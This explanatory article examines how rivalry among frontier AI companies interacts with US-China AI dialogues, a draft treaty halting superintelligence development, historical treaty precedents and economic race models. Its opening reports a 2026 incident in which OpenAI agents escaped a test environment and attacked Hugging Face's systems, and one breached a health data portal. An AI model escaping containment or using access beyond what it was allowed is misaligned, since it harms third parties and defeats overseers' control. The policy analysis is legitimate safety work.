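# Rules for competing AI companies alongside international agreements on AI risk

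## Who is competing to build advanced AI, and who makes rules for them?

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026 one of them, the American company OpenAI, was testing how well its models could attack software when it lost control of about 1,200 AI agents (programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps, with no person directing each step). The agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the episode as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training, slowed other development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra.

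The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a company's own test, not a state's policy. Such risks also cross borders. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as the US government's broadcaster VOA reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that wants to reduce these dangers has to deal with both the developers under its own jurisdiction and other governments, whose companies can do harm on its territory.

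### Two contests

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their leaders all signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026, CityNews reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are among the best known. Europe has fewer, and the most prominent independent one is Mistral AI in Paris. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. Mistral and several of the Chinese developers publish *open-weight models*, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The developer cannot withdraw access afterwards.

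The developers depend on suppliers, some of which are also their competitors. Chatham House, a London research institute, lists Nvidia and TSMC as suppliers of chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers of computing infrastructure. It says private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, except in China's state-directed laboratories.

These companies compete for revenue, customers, skilled staff and the prestige of reaching a new capability first. They compete within countries as much as between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, are all American. Chatham House observes that competition in AI rewards secrecy and speed, which gives companies a commercial reason to resist costly requirements such as disclosure or limits on capability. A developer that slows down or adds safeguards while its rivals do not is exercising *unilateral restraint*. That developer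 bears the disadvantages of the delay, although much of the benefit may go to other people.

Danger can spread in the same way. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with intruders from a test it had no part in. In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The *hazard externality* is the part of the danger a developer creates that falls on others, and that the developer therefore ignores.

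States compete for security, prestige and economic power. Some people believe that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, could dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who oppose racing, judge that China does not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

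Chatham House puts reported private investment in AI in the United States at $110 billion, and says that investment in China was set to grow by 48 per cent, to $98 billion, in 2025. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

Each contest intensifies the other, partly through money. A state contract or joint investment gives a company revenue and the government a reason to want that company to succeed. Chatham House cites the Stargate and Genesis investments in the United States as examples of such partnerships. Companies also influence governments. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier. France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker duties on foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on) in the European Union's AI Act.

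Company leaders and politicians both appeal to national rivalry. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has written of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

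Commercial and national interests can conflict, as they do over chip sales to China. Nvidia earns its money by selling chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of the most prominent American supporters of selling advanced ones to China. In November 2026, the US government tightened its restrictions and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had estimated that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The effect of the new rules will depend on how thoroughly the United States enforces them.

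### What governments have agreed with one another

An *intergovernmental agreement* is a treaty or a less formal arrangement between states. A treaty binds the states that join it but applies to companies only through national law. An informal arrangement might not bind anyone. Campaigners and scholars have drafted treaties on advanced AI, but the arrangements that the United States and China reached in 2026 are informal.

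Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, as Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists it seventh of eight items. The list is not a treaty, and its item on AI puts no duty on any company.

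The leaders announced the incident channel only in outline. The White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally setting off a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson, also speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and wanted both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that touched nuclear command systems. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council,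 told VOA that the September results might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship could bear.

Both governments had said the next exchange would take place in or by November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told reporters he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

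Bessent reported a more specific understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military action by itself. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. TechRadar added in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. AsiaOne and KJZZ mention no separate session of the dialogue in their accounts of the trip, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange went beyond the leaders' conversation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Meanwhile, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

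Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (2023), in Seoul (2024), in Paris (2025) and in New Delhi (2026). The joint declarations from these summits have no legal force. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Park declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris one.

The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss policy. Neither can give orders to a state or a company. In an analysis written before the July incident, Chatham House says that the UN generally cannot override its members' political will on technology, and that its habit of deciding by consensus pushes texts towards the least that all members will accept. It grants that such negotiations still show a willingness to talk and make further cooperation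 possible.

### What a government can require of a company

Even a modest agreement between states can depend on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

A government could impose many duties besides reporting. It could set a *standard*, which is a written requirement for how a developer must work. If a frontier developer has trained a model that can break into a hospital's computers, for example, a standard could require the developer to test the model's hacking ability only on machines with no internet connection. Developers also write rules for themselves. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published plan for which safeguards to apply when its models reach particular capabilities.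 Where no law requires the plan, the developer is free to rewrite it.

An *audit* is an independent check on whether the developer follows the standard or its own plan. An auditor may visit once to read documents, or may stay. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed such evaluators for the whole industry in September 2026 and compared them, as Holland & Knight recounts, to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. The government can also require the developer to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessor then looks for flaws in it.

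*Liability* applies after the harm. If the model shuts down the hospital, the hospital or its patients can sue the developer, and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand. That reason is weaker if the developer is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. Legislators can also create a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects conduct from legal claims if it meets stated conditions, such as following an approved standard.

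A *condition of release* governs when outsiders can first use the model. The government might require certain tests first, or it might require *staged release*, in which the developer gives access to trusted users first and to wider groups later. The hospital's security staff could then use the model to find and repair weak points before attackers had it. These measures no longer work once an open-weight model is public, because nobody can recall the copies. They also don't cover *internal deployment*, a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the July incident ran on an internal research model.

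A *limit on pace* can apply before a dangerous model exists. *Pacing* means deliberately delaying when anyone develops AI above a given capability. Holland & Knight lists three things that Amodei suggested limiting: the computing power used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Another method is a checkpoint, where a model that could exploit software weaknesses by itself at a certain rate of success would have to pass specified safety tests before the developer took it further. Amodei proposed these as measures that companies would coordinate on, which raises questions of competition law, but a government could also impose them.

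Any of these instruments can be a *common rule*, a limit or duty that applies to every competing developer in a jurisdiction at once, so none falls behind its domestic rivals by obeying. But jurisdictions overlap. The European Union has its AI Act, and several American states have passed their own AI laws. Bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would set federal safety standards, require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and make incident reporting mandatory, according to CityNews. Lawmakers had not yet agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws on the same matter, which is called *preemption*.

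## Why might agreements between governments not be enough?

A treaty between governments binds companies only through national laws, which states may pass late or enforce poorly. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and developers replace their models faster than that. If a treaty limits one activity, companies can keep racing in activities it doesn't cover. Companies also hold much of the information that inspectors would need, and they influence what their governments are willing to sign.

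A draft treaty from November 2025 is a good test case because it is about as strict as an agreement could be. A weakness in it probably affects milder agreements too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The institute regards superintelligence built with today's methods as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

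### What the draft would require of companies

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much, so the limit is lower than what leading companies were already using. Developers could keep running older models but could train them further with no more than 10^23 FLOP.

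Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to estimate the size of the run and give officials supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the data centre, check that the developer used only techniques from an approved list, and each give written approval before training began. Officials could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its behaviour worried them.

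Chip owners with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to keep their chips in a declared facility and accept continuous monitoring. States would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Owners would have to give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips, and could not scrap even broken ones without supervision. Private owners would generally keep their property, though some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely. The threshold is 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24.

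The draft would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models and into more efficient AI chips. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

### From a treaty to a company

These duties all depend on national law. Each state would have to outlaw the forbidden training, assign an agency to police research, and authorize penalties by law. It would also need the power to demand records from chip owners and to let foreign inspectors into private buildings.

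Scher and colleagues looked for American laws that could serve as a basis. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation, a power that could cover moving chips. Export-control law treats sharing certain technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private person, produces it. Courts have not settled whether that is compatible with freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine planning an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Congress wrote none of these laws to stop a company from training a model, so it would probably have to pass a new one.

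The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, the first legally binding treaty on AI, for example, leaves implementation to its signatories. They "shall adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to carry it out (quoted in the Lawfare article *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer, 2025). Only states owe this duty, so a company cannot breach it. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) pointed out that the convention also lacks a robust system for reporting on compliance and enforcing it.

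Passing a law does not guarantee its enforcement. Local governments in China protected polluting factories from national air-quality rules for years, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A province that depends on an AI company for jobs and prestige might protect it in the same way.

States have solved this problem before, with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments signed it in January 1993 and it took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and obliges every member to pass criminal laws that apply to people and companies on its territory. The convention lists chemicals that could help to make weapons. Companies that handle more than set amounts of them report to a national authority, which passes the declarations to an international organisation in The Hague. Its inspectors then visit private plants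 as well as military sites. A member can also demand a short-notice *challenge inspection* of any site it suspects, although none did in the first 25 years.

Even with this machinery, the convention was slow to reach American companies. The United States ratified it in April 1997, and Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. The Department of Commerce published detailed rules for industry at the end of 1999, and international inspectors began visiting private American plants in 2000. The Act lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

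The convention is therefore good evidence that a treaty can govern private companies, provided that each state implements it domestically. But AI differs in two important ways. First, chemical companies earned little from the activities the convention banned, and a pesticide maker could comply and keep selling pesticides. The 2025 draft would forbid frontier developers from building the more capable models on which they stake their future. Second, chemical inspectors can take a sample and identify what is in it, but nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but chose to limit computing power because officials can measure it.

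### Treaties are slow and models are not

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1994. Nuclear warheads changed so little in that time that the treaty's original aim still made sense.

After such a delay, a limit on AI training that negotiators set at the start of the talks could easily be useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Over nine years, it would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when talks begin would take about 5 × 10^19 when they end, far below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

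The draft treaty concentrated on the training of new models, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to the development of superintelligence just by running. It warned that more dangerous models would also require controls on everyday use, which would be more intrusive and harder to verify. Within a year, the attack on Hugging Face made a limit on training look incomplete, although it does not prove that running models can build their successors. If the treaty took effect now, developers could keep running models they had already trained.

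Some treaties move faster than others, though. Governments agreed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after only about nine months of formal negotiation. A two-thirds majority can tighten its limits on chemicals already covered without every member ratifying the change. The 2025 draft would allow even faster changes, since the head of its technical body could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

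National lawmaking can be slow too, as the unfinished bills in Congress show, but a government can adopt a domestic rule, and later correct it, without a rival's consent. The delay in reaching a treaty is mainly a reason to have such rules in place in the meantime.

### Racing below the limit

The leading naval powers limited their battleships and agreed to scrap dozens of large ships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers, a smaller class of warship, without limiting their number. Britain, Japan and the United States then competed in building cruisers of exactly the permitted size, which were not limited until another treaty in 1930.

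AI companies would have similar ways around a limit on computing power. The most obvious is to get more out of each permitted operation. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that requires 10^24 FLOP today would require 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft would let companies train models below that level without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

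This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing power. According to the draft, such a ban is normally a bad idea, but there is no apparent way to make the halt work without it. If states could enforce the ban, it would close the largest gap. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any limit of this kind can last, because they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

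Companies would still compete in other ways even under a well-enforced ban. The draft encourages specialised AI for purposes such as medicine and industrial automation. Its definition of training methods leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompting, so companies could keep building more effective agents from old models. Officials could test newly trained models, but mainly to find out whether the limits needed to change. The draft sets no general standard for how carefully a company must secure an agent before a hospital or a bank uses it. Companies would still have commercial reasons to skimp on security, and only national rules would stop them.

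Racing below a limit might still be much safer than racing without one. Separately, economists and others have tried to work out with formal models how much danger the competition itself adds.

### What companies know and inspectors do not

Governments can find large data centres without much help from the companies that own them. Scher and colleagues judge that a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably track sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

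Once inspectors have found a data center, they can measure its power use, heat and network traffic. These measurements give some clues to what the chips are doing, but they do not reveal whether a developer has discovered a better training method or what its latest model can do. To learn that, inspectors need access to the code, the data, the model and the people who built it. A company can keep much of this internal, as the unreleased model behind most of the July agents shows.

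McBride and Thierer consider it a decisive weakness of international agreements that an effective treaty would require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code. They think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant this access when so much commercial and military advantage is at stake. They point out that companies refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access to their technology, in which they had invested heavily.

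Arms inspectors have usually been able to check compliance without learning how to build better weapons. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles that left certain factories, but they could not go inside. With AI, American and Chinese developers would have to show officials from the other country the code that proves they obeyed the rules, and a rival might learn from that code how to build a stronger model.

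The draft contains several safeguards against this. Inspectors could not remove data from the site. They could ask a company to rerun some of its declared work and check that the results matched. Employees who reported violations would have legal protection and a right to asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent them from speaking. The number of people to watch might be manageable, because the authors estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. The larger figure is a rough estimate based on adding up the contributors named by six developers and allowing for the rest.

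Chips that report on their own use could eventually replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect a secure version to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, a domestic regulator or an embedded evaluator has an advantage over a foreign inspector, because a company has less reason to fear that its own government will pass its methods to a competitor abroad. That government could share a summary with other states and keep the code to itself, though the other states would have to trust the summary.

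### Who shapes what governments will sign

Companies take part directly in international AI policy. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen of them signed voluntary safety commitments. Csernatoni warns that when influential companies help to set the rules, the rules may serve the companies' interests.

AI companies also affect how governments see one another. Rendall and colleagues argue that the technology industry does much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of an AI race with China. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat. A government that believes it is in a race will be reluctant to sign an agreement that might slow it down.

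It is hard to know how much lobbying by companies matters. Evidence that they lobby does not show that they prevented a particular agreement, and politicians have their own reasons to worry about China. Amodei's proposals for limits and the split over chip sales show that the companies also want different things. Campaigners for slower development lobby too, and McBride and Thierer say that such groups encouraged the alarm around the first AI summit, in 2023.

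An industry can come to support a treaty, as happened with the Montreal Protocol. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. In 1986 the main American industry group and DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits.

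American CFC producers had several motives for supporting a treaty, and historians still dispute how much each mattered. British scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The producers also feared that Congress or the courts would restrict them alone, and they preferred a treaty that covered their foreign competitors too. Substitutes for CFCs were possible but more expensive, so few customers would buy them unless governments made CFCs scarce.

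The protocol took effect in January 1989. Industrial countries first agreed to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs within about ten years, and later moved the date for a complete phase-out up to 1996. Members also restricted CFC trade with non-members. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency divided the permitted output among existing producers based on how much each had made in 1986. This shared limit made the producers' remaining CFCs more valuable. Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, which recovered some of the extra profit, and amended the Clean Air Act that same year to phase them out.

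National rules and the treaty therefore reinforced each other. The threat of a purely American law made producers more willing to accept an international one, and the treaty then made strict American rules less costly for them. Something similar could happen with AI if developers expected tough domestic regulation and wanted their foreign competitors to face it too.

But CFCs made up a small part of DuPont's sales, and the company could sell the substitutes. A frontier developer has no obvious product to sell in place of more capable models. Governments could count CFCs in tonnes, and scientists could measure the damage in the atmosphere, whereas the worst dangers of advanced AI remain predictions. Industry support can also skew the rules, because a developer that expects to meet a safety rule more cheaply than its rivals has a reason both to back the rule and to have it written in its own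 favour.

### Is only an international halt enough?

Some people would object that rules for companies are a distraction. Scher and colleagues call preventing superintelligence until it is safe the only acceptable solution. They argue that nobody, including regulators and the people who write standards, knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue human goals. A licence would then certify something that no one can check. If one careful company or country stopped, others would carry on, so the halt has to be global. They add that governments do not tolerate anything like a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in other fields. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at at least 10 per cent if AI came to outperform people at every task.

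Anyone who accepts these premises has reason to fear that a law on testing or audits would make legislators feel they had dealt with the problem while companies continued towards superintelligence. This worry is serious for rules that declare frontier training safe enough to proceed, but much less so for rules on incident reporting, chip records or whistleblower protection, because an international halt would need all of these. Scher and colleagues themselves recommend that the United States start now with confidential information-sharing between developers and officials, and a government team to assess models.

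The premises are also open to dispute. Survey answers about an unprecedented event are opinions and cannot establish how likely it is. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that safety research can keep up with new capabilities, could reasonably prefer domestic rules that leave most development legal.

### The case against safety treaties

In January 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and the summits between Trump and Xi, McBride and Thierer argued that the United States should not sign any binding treaty on AI safety. They objected that countries cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means when people within a single country disagree about it. They also feared that an international limit on what AI systems may do could weaken the US Constitution's protection of speech. These are good reasons to distrust a treaty built on broad values, but they apply less well to one that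 limits the size of training runs or requires states to report accidents, since neither measure depends on a shared idea of fairness.

Their main argument is that authoritarian states will cheat. They conclude that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and that rivals would use American restraint to catch up. The second objection also applies to purely domestic rules. The history of arms control partly supports them. North Korea left the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and tested a bomb in 2006, and the United States withdrew from the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019, saying that Russia was violating it. But "never" is too strong, because START required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to give up more than 4,000 warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years.

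Those inspectors were looking for objects that are difficult to make and to hide. McBride and Thierer argue that this is becoming less true of AI as the cost of training falls. Scher and colleagues reply that the most advanced chips still come from very few places. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain. As that supply chain grows and each chip can do more, a treaty that relies on counting chips will become harder to verify.

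## How much does competition between companies add to speed and risk?

Nobody can measure directly how much competition speeds up AI or makes it more dangerous, because that would require rerunning the last few years with a single developer. The evidence is mainly mathematical models and expert opinion, and most of it suggests that competition adds to the danger. How much it adds depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check, such as how strongly the market rewards being first.

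### Cutting corners to win

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. They imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone.

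In the model, a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's safe victory depends on a parameter called enmity. With an enmity of 0, the team is just as happy if a rival wins safely and has no reason to cut corners on safety. With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that enmity is 1 and each team's skill is somewhere from 0 to 2, but no team knows any team's skill, including its own. With two teams, both do best by taking full care, and there is no disaster. With four, each takes only half the possible care, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Care benefits a team only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

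Information about skill also makes this race more dangerous. The chance of disaster is zero when neither of the two teams knows its own or the other's skill, a third when each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent when each knows both. In that last case, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so two evenly matched teams take almost none. These percentages follow from the rules of the game and are not forecasts for real companies.

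In the model, the teams choose their level of care once and cannot change it in response to a rival's actions. The model also does not include time, so it cannot measure how much sooner a powerful AI arrives because of the race.

### A race with a calendar

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate dates and probabilities for the race between AI developers. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers go through this period at the same time, each with its own computers.

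A developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. The part that goes to capability research is its *research share*. In the starting scenario, each developer puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates as AI helps with the research, so developers need about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish.

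If a developer lowers its research share from x0 to x, the new length of the takeoff period, T(x), follows from this formula:

e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x0/x)^ε × (e^(γT0) − 1)

T0 is the original 18 months. The exponent ε measures how much extra computing power helps. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast. The growth rate γ assumes that a developer's total computing power doubles every six months. With ε at one half, its research capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12).

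Suppose a developer halves its research share from 50 to 25 per cent. Over 18 months, 2^(18/12) is 2.83, so the bracket on the right is 1.83. Halving the share multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. The developer therefore finishes when 2^(T/12) reaches 3.59, after 22.1 months, which is about four months later than if it had kept the share at 50 per cent.

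The delay is so short because the developer keeps getting more computers. By the time it reaches the difficult later stages, even a quarter of its computing power is a large amount. The developer would have to cut its research share to 0.06 per cent, less than an eight-hundredth of the original, to stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. A rule that reduces the share of computing power spent on research but lets the total keep growing would have to be very strict to add much time.

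### Danger, delay and the prize

The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI that destroys the value of all three companies. Gan divides the danger into two parts. *State hazard* comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, so it accumulates each month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger AI model with unknown properties, so it accumulates with each gain in capability. Each contributes half of the total danger in the starting scenario.

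In the model, a year of safety research at the starting rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months of exposure to the AI models already in use. Delay therefore makes the world safer only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. With no safety progress, delay would only add danger, and even a single authority in charge of all three developers would have no reason to slow down.

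The companies also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value at the end of the takeoff period. Arriving early makes a company more likely to win the prize, but not certain to, because customers might later switch. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If one company were a year ahead of two rivals that were level with each other, it would win 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

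Arriving a month later lowers a developer's expected payoff by 0.25 per cent because it values later income slightly less, and by another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize. The delay also reduces the hazard, but only by a third as much as if all three developers slowed down. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least 8.25 per cent, three times the developer's total loss of 2.75 per cent.

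If a common rule makes all three developers slow down together, none of them loses ground in the contest. The only remaining loss is the 0.25 per cent for waiting, which the industry weighs against the whole reduction in danger. The prize therefore makes a developer 11 times more reluctant to slow down, and the hazard externality triples that reluctance.

The table shows how these incentives affect speed and danger. The 37 months in the third row come from applying the arrival formula to the research share that Gan gives. The other figures come directly from the paper.

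| Arrangement for three developers | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all of the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
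| A common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule here is the pace that maximises the companies' joint value. That value leaves out what the public would gain from better AI sooner and what people outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe. A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a ban on capability research. The last row, a delay of at most a year, is easier to imagine as a policy, but it removes much less of the danger.

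The contest for the prize and developers' failure to count all of the danger they add both raise the chance of catastrophe, and each multiplies the effect of the other. The share of the extra danger that comes from the contest therefore depends on which is removed first. If the prize first stops rewarding speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If developers first start to count all of the danger they add, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and the contest explains the remaining 39 per cent of the improvement. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent.

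Gan repeats the calculation for a case where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, which a common rule would reduce to 3.8 per cent. The contest for the prize accounts for 69 per cent of that reduction if counted first and 20 per cent if counted second, or 44 per cent on average. When the danger is smaller, the hazard externality accounts for more of the race than the contest does.

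### If only one company slows down

In this model, a limit adopted by one developer reduces risk far less than a limit that applies to all three. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, and this reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone.

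Milder restraint has a similar result. If one developer cuts its research share to 10 per cent, its rivals raise theirs to 46 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 68 per cent. With all three at 10 per cent, it would be 52 per cent.

Rivals might speed up when one company slows down a little. In Gan's equations, their response depends on the number of companies and on how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps anyway. Rivals also slow down if the prize is relatively large, but speed up if it is small. The three-company scenario is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals don't change speed when one company slows down slightly.

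A model by three political economists gives more reason for optimism about restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. The commitment needs to be convincing because rivals have little reason to slow down if the company can quietly abandon its promise.

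Their model also helps explain why the head of an AI company might warn about AI while racing to build it. A catastrophe would hurt the company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda says they do this "because other firms are racing." Such a company could sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to slow down alone.

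### More companies, or fewer?

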